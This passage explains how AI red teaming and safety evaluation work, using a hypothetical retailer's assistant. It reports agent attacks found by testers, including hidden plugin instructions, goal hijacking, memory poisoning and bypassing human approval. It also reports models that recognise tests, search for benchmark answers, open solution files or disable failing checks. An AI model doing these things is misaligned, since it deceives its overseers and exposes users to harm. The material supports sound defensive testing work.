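Where possible, the team matches the techniques to ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogues of attack methods kept by the non-profit MITRE. This lets the team describe a scammer's email and a biased image generator in the same format. The scheme also works when nobody intends harm. If an ordinary user asks for a summary and the assistant includes a meeting that never happened, the actor is harmless, but the team can still record a weakness and an impact.

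The team starts planning from impact, the last part of the scheme. It asks what harm the product could do, then works backwards to how that harm could happen. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that this makes findings more relevant to real risks than starting from a favourite attack. The same model might draft fiction in one product and summarise patients' records in another, and a trick that makes it write something rude matters much less than an error in a medical record.

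The retailer's red team might start from the possibility that a stranger learns of a customer's illness, and then trace several routes to that outcome: a search program that ignores permissions, a hostile letter, or an email that the assistant sends to the wrong address. A team that started from prompt injection might find only the hostile letter. But a team that starts from impacts can only work backwards from harms it has thought of.

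Microsoft's red team identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for reducing them. The red team's report is therefore not evidence that anyone has reduced those risks.

### What the operations found

Much academic work on attacking AI uses a model's internal numbers to calculate which changes to an input are most likely to make the model fail. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that prompts people wrote by hand often worked just as well. Real attackers are more likely to use such prompts because they require no special access and little computing power. In one operation, the team found that a model that accepts both text and images had weaker safeguards against harmful instructions in images than in text. Simple attacks that combined a few ordinary steps to target the whole system also worked well.

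This lesson comes from experience with products from 2021 to 2024, not from a controlled comparison of methods. Developers have since trained their models to resist many simple attacks. But manual attacks still worked in 2025, when participants in the competition described earlier broke published defences in every scenario.

The team also found faults unrelated to the model. One AI video-processing product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-handling program. That version had a well-known flaw called server-side request forgery, which lets an outsider make a company's server send requests for them. Microsoft says an attacker could have used it to gain higher privileges in the system. A conventional check of outside libraries against lists of known vulnerabilities should find such a flaw, but a company that replaced its penetration test with a chatbot red team could easily miss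 it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also distinguish red teaming from benchmarking. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, so it can only measure harms that someone has already defined. Red teamers can examine new abilities or unfamiliar uses and describe harms that have no test yet. In one operation, their team examined whether a model's persuasive abilities could help automate scams. In another, it posed as users in distress to see how a chatbot responded.

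The number of problems a red team finds is a poor measure of a product's safety. If red teams report twelve problems in one product and three in another, the first product may be less safe, or its testers may have had more time. Once a red team has described a new failure, testers can write test cases for it and measure how often it occurs. Microsoft recommends repeated rounds of red teaming, measurement and repair, which it expects to make attacks harder but never to make a system completely safe.

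### Inside teams and outside experts

An internal team such as Microsoft's can test a product before release, with access to its design and the engineers who built it. But the team's members work for the company that wants to sell the product, and Feffer and colleagues suggest that they may never recommend blocking a release because of this conflict of interest. Outsiders may be more willing to recommend blocking a release, but they usually have no power to enforce that recommendation.

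Feffer and colleagues cite a survey of people at leading AI laboratories, in which 98% agreed that laboratories should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. Outside experts can supply knowledge that a company lacks. In the exercises Feffer and colleagues examined, experts generally had more time than members of the public. Two of the exercises ran for six or seven months before the model's release, while crowdsourced testers typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task.

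Microsoft announced a programme of this kind, the External Red Team Alliance, on 27 July 2026 in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026). Microsoft says that finding many of the most serious failures now requires specialist, multilingual or regional knowledge that no single internal team has. The alliance includes 18 universities on six continents (Microsoft, *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, 2026).

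One member is Emily Tseng's laboratory at the University of Washington. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports that the university received an unrestricted gift of $25,000 to support her research. Unrestricted money lets researchers choose their questions, but doesn't commit anyone to testing a particular product before release. Some developers have made closer arrangements that give outside evaluators standing access to their systems.

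### Public exercises

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, tried to break models from leading AI companies. A White House article, *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), describes it as the first public event of its kind. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested eight models on 21 topics, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* reports that they exchanged 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations, or about eight conversations per person. KQED's *Thousands of Hackers Just Tried to Break AI Chatbots at Def Con* describes one participant who got a chatbot to reveal a credit card number it was supposed to keep secret.

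A large crowd brings a wide range of people, but each has little time. Feffer and colleagues found that participants in crowdsourced exercises tended to stay with risks that were easy to demonstrate, so the harder ones may have gone untested. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* reports that the organisers changed the task the following year and asked for flaws that the model card did not mention. A model card describes what a model is supposed to do and how well, so a single successful trick was no longer enough, and participants had to show that the developer's description was incomplete.

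NIST's ARIA pilot (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) compared red teaming with other kinds of testing. Five organisations submitted seven applications (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). The red teaming took place in September and October 2024 and was open to any adult living in the United States. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), 457 people enrolled.

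The red teamers tried to make a television guide reveal plot twists, a meal planner ignore dietary needs, and a travel planner invent places or routes. These failures were safe substitutes for more serious ones. According to the full report (NIST, 2025), spoilers represented private, proprietary or dangerous information, and invented routes represented confident false statements. An application could also fail by withholding information it was allowed to give, so it could not pass by refusing every request.

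NIST also tested the applications in two other ways. In model testing, it gave them a fixed list of prompts. In field testing, people used them for ordinary purposes, such as planning a real trip. The table shows NIST's example scores, from 0 to 10, for three applications. A higher score means a greater risk that the application's output is not valid or reliable.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Ordinary use |
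|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing one application with another, because their tasks differed. Within each row, though, the three kinds of test gave quite different results. Fixed prompts revealed almost no problems in the travel planner, but red teamers and ordinary users both found more. The television guide scored worse in ordinary use than in red teaming or with fixed prompts. These differences are only suggestive, because the fixed lists had between three and eight prompts each and the scores for the other two tests include the testers' opinions.

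Annotators who read 508 dialogues from the pilot could not always tell whether an application had broken its rules, even with harmless topics. In the larger of NIST's two sets of judgements, they answered 185 times that it had, 445 times that it had not, and 111 times that they could not tell.

Two later exercises had more specific aims. For an event at the CAMLIS security conference in October 2024, the organisers chose red teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA exercise. The participants tested office software that used generative AI and judged whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was a useful guide for red teaming. Participants in a Singapore exercise at the end of 2024 looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. Kennedy and colleagues say the results of the Singapore exercise also provided data for new benchmarks.

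### What automation gains

Manual testing is slow, and a model may fail on only a few of many attempts. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit, can create prompts, vary their wording or format, continue a conversation with the system under test, and score the replies. Microsoft said when it released PyRIT in 2024 that, in one exercise on a Copilot product, its red team had generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the answers in hours instead of weeks.

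Another open-source tool, garak, from the chip company Nvidia, works more like a conventional vulnerability scanner. It sends a model ready-made sets of test prompts, called probes, and uses detectors to flag replies that show a known failure. This makes it easy to repeat the same checks after a supplier changes its model, but a good result covers only failures that garak has a probe and a working detector for.

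Newer tools automate more of the process or run earlier in development. Microsoft built RAMPART, released in May 2026, on top of PyRIT. According to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Releases Open Source AI Safety Tools for Agent Development* (2026), PyRIT mainly helps security researchers examine a finished system from the outside, whereas RAMPART is for engineers who are still building one. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent handles the technical work of a red-teaming operation. The system sorts findings by severity, links them to lists of known risks such as OWASP's, and leaves strategy to the human operator. According to the paper's subtitle, this reduces the time needed "from weeks to hours".

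People still influence the results of an automated test through the instructions they write. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured this influence in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They had a language model rewrite instructions from five real exercises for three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. The same attacking model then wrote 100 attacks from each set, and an automated method refined them against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks.

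The wording of the instructions alone changed how often attacks succeeded. Instructions that named a harm very broadly or very precisely produced more successful attacks than those in between, as did short and long instructions compared with medium-length ones. Success rates were also higher when instructions included examples, but lower when they explicitly defined the harm. This complicates test planning, because a clear definition also makes a finding easier to judge. All the attackers in this experiment were models, so these patterns may not hold for human red teamers.

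### What people still find, and what it costs them

Bullwinkel and colleagues give three reasons for keeping people involved. An automated grader can recognise hate speech fairly well, but it is less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, where an expert may have to decide whether an answer is dangerous. Testers from different cultures can recognise harms that a model trained mostly on English text would miss. Judging a chatbot's reply to someone in distress also takes some understanding of how that person might feel when they read it.

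The first reason is probably weaker now than it was in January 2025, because models have become much better at specialised subjects. The other two depend less on factual knowledge. At the retailer, for example, staff who have dealt with grieving or angry customers may notice that a correct answer about a refund sounds cruel, which a grader that checks facts against the returns policy would miss.

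Red teamers test whether a system will produce disturbing material, such as descriptions of violence and self-harm, so they may have to read or look at a lot of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues say teams need procedures that let testers stop when they need to, and mental health support. Their advice is brief, and they don't report how often testers suffer harm or which kinds of support work best.

Gillespie, Shaw, Gray and Suh (2024) compare red teaming to content moderation, in which people review violent or abusive posts for social media companies. The comparison suggests that exposure to disturbing material is a particular risk in public exercises and short-term contracts, since volunteers and temporary workers may have no employer to turn to afterwards. Automation can help by generating and sorting material before a person sees it. But if people review only the replies that a tool has flagged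 as harmful, a larger share of what they read will be disturbing.

### Red teams for agents

A red team for agents, like the injection tests described earlier, has to check what the agent does as well as what it writes. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the team also looks for harmful actions that result from inputs spread over several sessions. It checks whether the agent has abilities its developers have not declared, whether it stays within its limits on authority and spending, and how it handles malformed requests to its tools. PyRIT can now score an agent's tool calls as well as its text.

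The same work also suggests checking whether investigators can use the system's records to explain how each failure happened. If they can't, the gap in the records is a second finding. For example, if the retailer's assistant emailed a customer's details to a stranger, the retailer would need to know which letter or file had led to the email.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on 12 months of red teaming agents that were already in use. The company had published a first list of ways agents can fail in April 2025, based largely on interviews and predictions. The operations confirmed some of the predictions and contradicted others, and Microsoft added seven categories:

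- a compromised outside component, such as a plugin whose description contains hidden instructions;
- goal hijacking, in which instructions that appear to belong to the task give the agent a different aim;
- false claims of authority by one agent that another agent accepts without checking;
- visual attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen;
- contamination of a session, in which early material influences later decisions although no single step looks suspicious;
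- abuse of plugins and of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools;
- disclosure of the agent's own design, such as the names of its tools.

In the last category, a failure that is minor in a chatbot can be serious in an agent. A chatbot that reveals its standing instructions may only embarrass its owner, but an agent that reveals which tools it has and when it asks for approval gives an attacker much of what they need to plan the next step. Many of the most damaging attacks by Microsoft's testers depended on such details. The testers often got them just by asking, which supports the earlier finding that simple methods work.

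Indirect prompt injection was still the most reliable method of attack. A single successful injection could place false instructions in an agent's memory, and the agent would then use them in later sessions. Testers bypassed the requirement for a person to approve risky actions more consistently than any other safeguard. Some failures were visible only across a whole session, which most of the systems could not monitor. Microsoft concludes that testing the model alone will miss several of these problems, and that red teams have to follow tasks from beginning to end.

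Microsoft's findings are valuable evidence of what can go wrong, but they are hard to use for estimating likelihood. Microsoft describes the frequency of some failures as "high" or "very high" without giving the number of operations or the share in which each failure appeared. Its testers were also trying to cause failures, so even exact figures would not show how often customers encounter them.

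### Can red teaming reassure without informing?

Vague reporting of this kind was already a problem in 2024, when Feffer and colleagues examined six well-known exercises and 104 research papers. The exercises, which included tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude as well as the DEF CON event, had little in common. Some tested for a specific danger, such as a threat to national security, while others looked for any "harmful" behaviour. Some used experts, and others used crowds or language models. The research papers also differed in what an attacker could do. In some, the attacker could only type prompts, while in others the attacker could tamper with the training data.

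Specific examples of the harmful behaviour found were published for only three of the six exercises, and the full cost was disclosed for none of them. All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision against releasing the model. The developers may have reduced the risks enough to justify release, but they often left out the details of their fixes, which made it difficult for outsiders to tell whether the fixes had worked.

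Of the 104 research papers, 69 dealt only with content whose harmfulness people may reasonably dispute, such as violent images. Another 19 dealt only with failures that Feffer and colleagues consider unacceptable in any setting, such as leaks of private information. Those failures may well matter more to a company like the retailer.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", a show of safety that does little to provide it. They do not reject the practice itself, and in all six exercises red teamers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They object to treating a statement that a model was red-teamed as if it were a result.

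*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* similarly argues that current exercises focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models. In its older sense, red teaming also included questioning whether a proposed solution suited the problem. A red team for the retailer could ask whether the assistant needs permission to send email, instead of only testing how well it resists misuse of that permission.

Several groups have tried to make red teaming more consistent. Feffer and colleagues offer a list of questions to ask before, during and after an exercise, including which version is being tested, what backgrounds and instructions the testers have, and who is responsible for repairs. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide*, published in January 2025, divides the work into four areas: the model, its implementation in a product, the surrounding infrastructure, and behaviour while the system is running. This partly addresses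 the complaint about scope, because an assessor who follows the guide would notice if a team had tested the model but not the email tool. However, a guide can't ensure that anyone publishes the results.

Kennedy and colleagues present public exercises as a reply to a different criticism, that internal teams are too uniform and rely on their own company's definitions of harm. Opening the work to hundreds of people widens the range of testers, but time is still limited and the organisers still choose the tasks. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announces work with CAISI and NIST on shared datasets and more reproducible methods for adversarial testing. If this work succeeds, different teams could repeat each other's tests, but as of May 2026 it was still a plan.

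The review published in November 2026 suggests that disclosure has remained uneven. Feffer, Qian and colleagues looked at 228 exercises and methods, 38 relying on people and 190 on automation. Some reports included the full instructions to testers, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and others mentioned red teaming without describing the instructions. Feffer and colleagues consider results "uninterpretable" without these instructions. The review identifies 13 features on which instructions differ, including the definition of harm, the testers' expertise and the time available, and recommends that every report disclose at least these 13.

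Developers have good reason to keep some details private, since publishing working attacks would help attackers. But disclosing most of the 13 features carries little of that risk. A developer can say that five doctors spent two weeks looking for dangerous medical advice, and that nobody tested languages other than English, without publishing any prompts. If the retailer's supplier says only that it has red-teamed its model, the retailer can ask for this kind of description and a list of what the supplier changed afterwards. The retailer would still need to red-team its own assistant, because the supplier's testers have never seen the retailer's customer letters or used its email tool.

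## How far can the test results be trusted?

Suppose the retailer's staff have tested its assistant by planting instructions in letters, asking about refunds and searching answers for other customers' details, and they have a percentage for each test. A second team running the same tests a week later could get different percentages. Even if the percentages stayed the same, the tests could be measuring something other than the harm that worries the retailer.

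Governments have produced some of the most detailed evidence on these problems. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025) links official bodies from nine countries and the European Union. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three joint testing exercises that the network's members have published: a pilot by the US, UK and Singapore institutes in November 2024, a multilingual and cybersecurity exercise in February 2025, and an exercise on agents, without the United States, in July 2025. Members had published no further exercises as of November 2026.

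The table compares the multilingual exercise with the leakage and fraud part of the agent exercise. Singapore led both exercises. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual exercise, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the leakage and fraud tests. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test, so they treated the scores as a by-product.

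| | Chat answers, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Test cases per language | Up to 699 | 156 |
| Average share of acceptable results, for each of two models | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |
| Disagreement between LLM judge and people | Up to 18.9%, depending on language | 15–36% for one judge, 23–41% for the other |
| Runs behind the reported results | 1 | 1 |

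### Running the same test again

Developers can reduce the randomness in an LLM's choice of tokens by lowering a setting called temperature. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that even at a temperature of zero, the same prompt can produce different outputs, for example because of how the provider groups customers' requests for processing. The guide adds that two providers can offer the same model with materially different abilities, because one may have compressed it or limited how much text it accepts.

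An agent's average score can be steadier than its individual responses. South Korea's institute ran one of the agents five times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1 and saw no significant difference in its average pass rate. But Seah and colleagues also report that agents sometimes complied with one harmful task and refused a very similar one, for no clear reason.

The number of test cases also limits precision. If an agent passes 46% of 156 tasks, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 54%. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true pass rate in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. A difference of two percentage points between two agents would be about three tasks.

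How to narrow the interval depends on what the tester wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 as AI 800-3, separates two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The retailer cares about generalized accuracy because its customers will ask questions its staff didn't think of.

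Let *n* be the number of questions and *k* the number of attempts at each. Let *B* be the variance between questions, which is large when some are much harder than others, and *W* the average variance between attempts at the same question. For a simple average, the standard errors are

benchmark accuracy: √(*W* / *kn*)

generalized accuracy: √((*B* + *W*/*k*) / *n*)

Suppose an assistant answers 83% of 100 questions correctly. If it always gets the same 83 right and the same 17 wrong, the variance within questions (*W*) is zero, and repeating the test leaves the standard error for generalized accuracy at 3.8 percentage points. The tester can reduce it only by writing more questions. If instead the assistant has an 83% chance of answering each question correctly, the variance between questions (*B*) is zero, and ten attempts at each question reduce the standard error to 1.2 points.

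Real tests fall between these extremes. NIST compared two sets of tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. The models answered questions about small tables of data in one set and judged whether logical arguments were valid in the other. Their repeated answers to the same question were more consistent for the tables than for the logic, but their scores varied more from one table question to another. A tester with a fixed budget would do better to add new table questions and repeat the logic questions.

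NIST also recommends considering the generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method long familiar in other fields. In its simplest form, it treats the log-odds of a correct answer as the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and estimates both from all the results together. On data from 22 AI models and three benchmarks, this gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than averaging did. It also showed that the difficulty labels supplied with one science test had little relation to which questions the AI models found hard. The method requires more assumptions than averaging, although the tester can check some of them.

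With either method, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company that picks the model with the higher score in a vendor's table may therefore be choosing based on which questions happened to be in the test. Published scores do not always include an uncertainty interval that would reveal this. NIST says it still has to develop, among other things, a way to treat measurement uncertainty in the scores from its ARIA programme.

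### Small changes in wording and setting

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports that changing only the formatting of test questions, such as the spacing and punctuation between parts, changed the accuracy of Llama 2 13B by as much as 76 percentage points. This was the most extreme result, from a small, older model, and current models are probably much less sensitive to formatting. It still shows why a test with one phrasing per question may be measuring the effect of that phrasing.

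The test setup also affected the results of the agent exercise. The testers hid some malicious instructions in web pages and profile descriptions, but the agents often copied them as text without treating them as instructions. Seah and colleagues concluded that testers needed more realistic formats for planted instructions. An assessor who saw only the number of failed attacks might have overestimated the agents' resistance to better-written ones. A fault in one simulated tool could instead make agents look less capable than they were. The tool imitated the search function of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but rejected search terms that work on the real site, so agents that used the normal syntax failed.

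Testers can also accidentally fit a system to its test. If the retailer rewrites the assistant's instructions until it answers every refund question in the test correctly, the final score will be too high, because the staff chose wording that suits those questions. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests exploring with two to five cases, adjusting the system on 70–80% of the rest, and keeping the other 20–30% unseen until the final measurement. The proportions matter less when there are many cases.

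### Questions the model has already seen

A model can also score well because the test questions or answers were in its training text, which testers call contamination. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) checked for this with more than 1,000 new problems written in the style of a popular public test. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Contamination had inflated some scores, but it did not explain most of what the models could do.

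Keeping questions private reduces the risk. In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It starts with models that interpret images as well as text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*), so it is of little use to the retailer yet.

The retailer's own refund questions are unlikely to be in anyone's training data, but developers can train on public injection tests such as AgentDojo, either deliberately or by accident when they collect text from the web. A model with tools may also find the answers during the test. The Network gives examples of models that searched for benchmark answers online, opened solution files left in the test environment, or disabled checks they were failing. It advises testers to cut off internet access where the task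 doesn't need it, and to search the test records for cheating.

### When the grader is also a model

People can't read tens of thousands of answers, so testers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. The judge in the multilingual exercise disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu answers and 10.6% of Mandarin answers. In four of the ten languages, it disagreed with them on 5% of answers or fewer.

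Most often, the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one prompt, the user named a man, gave his address and asked about running a DNA test on a lock of his hair. The model explained what the test would require and recommended getting legal advice. The judge accepted this answer as factual and suitably cautious, but the human grader rejected it because its tone and detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

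Disagreement appeared greater for agents, although the exercises used different models and tasks. A judge of an agent has to follow a series of actions and decide whether the agent stopped soon enough. In one case, the user asked to transfer money from stolen accounts, and both judges classified the request as harmless. In other cases, an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. People counted that as a failure, while some judges passed it because the harm was incomplete. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but for Mandarin both were stricter.

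A larger test doesn't correct a biased judge. Let *f* be the true failure rate, *m* the share of failures that the judge misses, and *a* the share of good answers that it wrongly fails. The reported failure rate is then

*f*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *f*)*a*

When failures are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than real cases. Suppose the assistant discloses something it shouldn't in 2% of answers, and the judge misses 20% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other answers. The report will show a failure rate of 6.5%, more than three times the true rate. If the judge instead misses 30% of the failures and wrongly flags nothing, the report will show 1.4%.

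Raw agreement can also be a flattering measure. If people consider 90% of answers safe, a judge that marks everything safe agrees with them 90% of the time without having detected anything. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

On the kappa scale of agreement, a judge that marks everything safe scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, 18 bilingual annotators checked 3,000 outputs that GPT-4o had graded. The average kappa was 0.64, rising only to 0.67 when near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe", counted as partial agreement. Such a judge is useful for sorting answers, but its grades are weak evidence that failures are below 1%.

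A judge model may also favour its own answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude v1 about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and Zheng and colleagues thought they had too little data to establish a general bias. Vij and colleagues avoided the question by choosing a judge from a different model family than the models they tested.

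The Network recommends comparing any judge's grades with human grades on a representative sample. Testers can then use the sample to correct the judge's overall failure rate. If staff at the retailer grade 200 randomly chosen answers and find a failure rate two percentage points higher than the judge found on the same answers, they can add about two points to the judge's rate for the full set, with an interval that allows for the size of the sample. Statisticians call the general technique prediction-powered inference. Where ordinary code can check the outcome, as in AgentDojo, the retailer may not need a judge.

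Human grades are also imperfect. Annotators in the multilingual exercise sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. In the agent exercise, annotators disagreed about whether an agent could properly send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Unless staff agree on such questions beforehand, part of the failure rate will depend on who did the grading.

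### The same test in other languages and other hands

In the multilingual exercise, the safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though every language stayed within roughly 10–15% of the English result. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. On privacy, however, English did worse than other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, rather than to differences between graders.

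The agent exercise showed no such simple pattern. English had a slightly higher pass rate overall, about 40%, but only because one of the two agents did better in English. Translation also affected the results, because translators sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the simulated tool, which made the tool fail. The retailer can't infer from an English test how its assistant would treat Telugu-speaking customers, and it would need to check the translation before blaming the model for a poor Telugu score.

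Involving several teams revealed assumptions that a single team might have missed. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether a model would help to infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had already expired in Canada, so there was nothing for the model to refuse. South Korea's institute found that larger models generally behaved more safely than smaller ones, but in one family the larger model did worse on fraud. This may be partly because the LLM judge mislabelled the results.

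### Models that recognise a test

In one fraud task, the user asked an agent to invent an identity and use it to apply for a US social security number. The agent did so, and added that such simulations should be used responsibly. It might have refused the same request in real use, so the test may have overstated the danger. Seah and colleagues counted at least two English cases in which one agent seemed aware of the simulation, and at least five in which the other did. The crude tools had probably revealed the simulation in many of these cases, but not all.

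An error in the other direction would be more worrying, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models detect tests, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model acts differently in one, but it makes that possible.

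Testers can look for remarks about being tested in the model's written reasoning. The Network asks them to report any they find, but warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this unspoken awareness is still a research problem. Realistic tests help because they contain fewer clues. If every customer the retailer invents is called Test User and lives at 1 Example Street, those details strongly suggest a test.

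### Whether the score measures the harm

A test can produce results that are precise, correctly graded and free of contamination, and still measure the wrong thing. Evaluators use the term "construct validity" to describe whether a score measures what its name suggests, and "external validity" to describe whether the result holds under real conditions.

The pass rates for agents illustrate the problem of construct validity. An agent could fail these safety tests by behaving dangerously, but also by refusing a harmless task or being unable to use its tools. A 46% pass rate therefore does not mean that an agent behaved dangerously 54% of the time. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in execution failures. Refusals and broken tool calls are good reasons not to buy a product, but they are not leaks or frauds, so the retailer would need a separate count for each type of failure.

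Automatic grading can make this worse, because it rewards testers for choosing what a machine can score. It is easy to check whether an answer contains a customer's address, but much harder to check whether it lets the reader guess that the customer is ill.

How well test results apply to a product depends largely on how much the product, with its own documents, filters and users, differs from the tested model. This is why the retailer could not learn its own error rate from published hallucination scores. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that Network members agree that whole systems need to be evaluated, but that best practice for doing so is unsettled.

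*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a follow-up by the Singapore and South Korean institutes, comes closer to the retailer's situation. It covers 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival, in which nobody attacks the agent. The risks include the agent failing to notice that some text is a password, or to consider whether a recipient is inside or outside the organisation. The retailer would still have to rebuild such tasks around its own letters and couriers.

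### What measurement bodies now recommend

NIST's guidance on running benchmarks is AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It covers choosing a benchmark to suit a stated objective, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST announced it in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, as an initial public draft open for comment until 31 March. The Network's guide still cited the draft in July. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

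The Network's guide builds on that draft and is meant for outside evaluators. It recommends that they first define what they are measuring, run each test case several times, and publish the uncertainty with the results. It also recommends keeping full records of the model's outputs and the judge's decisions, along with the model version, the provider, the settings and whether safeguards were on. The

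 statistic should fit the purpose, with an average used for typical performance and a worst-case figure for assessing risk. The guide doesn't cover red teaming, most questions specific to agents, or how to interpret the results, so a company with an email-sending assistant will need other sources too.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is aimed more directly at organisations with their own product. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) It sets out a four-stage method for building a custom assessment from several kinds of test, each tied to something the organisation wants to measure. NIST released this as a draft too, and took comments until 6 October.

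### What a result of zero supports

Suppose the retailer runs 1,000 test conversations and finds no leaks. If the true leak rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence limit on *p* of about 3/*n*, or 0.3% for 1,000 conversations and 3% for 100. An assistant that handles 20,000 conversations a month could therefore leak in about 60 of them and still be consistent with the result of the 1,000-conversation test.

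Even this limit depends on the generous assumptions that the test conversations resemble a random sample of real ones and that the grader catches every leak. If the grader misses 30% of leaks, the limit rises from 0.3% to about 0.43%. A thousand attempts at the same ten questions give a good estimate for those ten but little information about others. The calculation doesn't work for adaptive attacks.

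Zero failures in a well-designed test can rule out a common fault and justify choosing one version of a product over another that failed 40 times on the same cases. The result applies only to the version and conditions tested, and it can't show that a failure is impossible. NIST (2026) has published a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that it says supports moving to continuous monitoring and updating of AI security.

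As in the injection tests, a clean result may also reflect a lack of skill. Technical failures were so frequent in the agent exercise that Seah and colleagues found it hard to judge how safely the agents would behave once they became more capable.

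## How are test results turned into a risk rating?

Turning even a reliable percentage into a risk rating requires judging how much harm a successful attack could do. If planted instructions work against the retailer's assistant in 3% of trials, the retailer still has to decide whether to release, restrict or withdraw the assistant. That rate might be tolerable if the assistant can only quote the returns policy, but alarming if it can email any customer's file to anyone.

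### From a success rate to a rate of harm

An injection test measures what happens once an attack has reached the model. To estimate how often harm follows, an assessor also needs to know how many attacks arrive and how many of them the other safeguards stop:

harmful events per year = hostile letters per year × share the assistant retrieves × attack success rate × share that gets past the remaining safeguards

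Suppose 50 hostile letters arrive each year, the assistant retrieves 40% of them, the model obeys 3% of those it reads, and the email rules let 10% of the resulting messages through. That makes 0.06 harmful events a year, or about one every 17 years. Only the 3% comes from the injection test. Search logs might provide the 40%, and a test of the email rules might provide the 10%, but the 50 is close to a guess. If the real number were 5,000, the retailer should expect six events a year. The multiplication also assumes that each percentage holds for the letters that got through the previous stage. That may not be true of the 10%, because an attacker who knows the email rules will write letters to get around them.

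Exposure, the number of occasions on which something can go wrong, is much easier to count for hallucination than for attacks, because a false answer can occur without an attacker. If the assistant handles 20,000 conversations a month and gives a false answer in 1% of them, that is 200 conversations a month.

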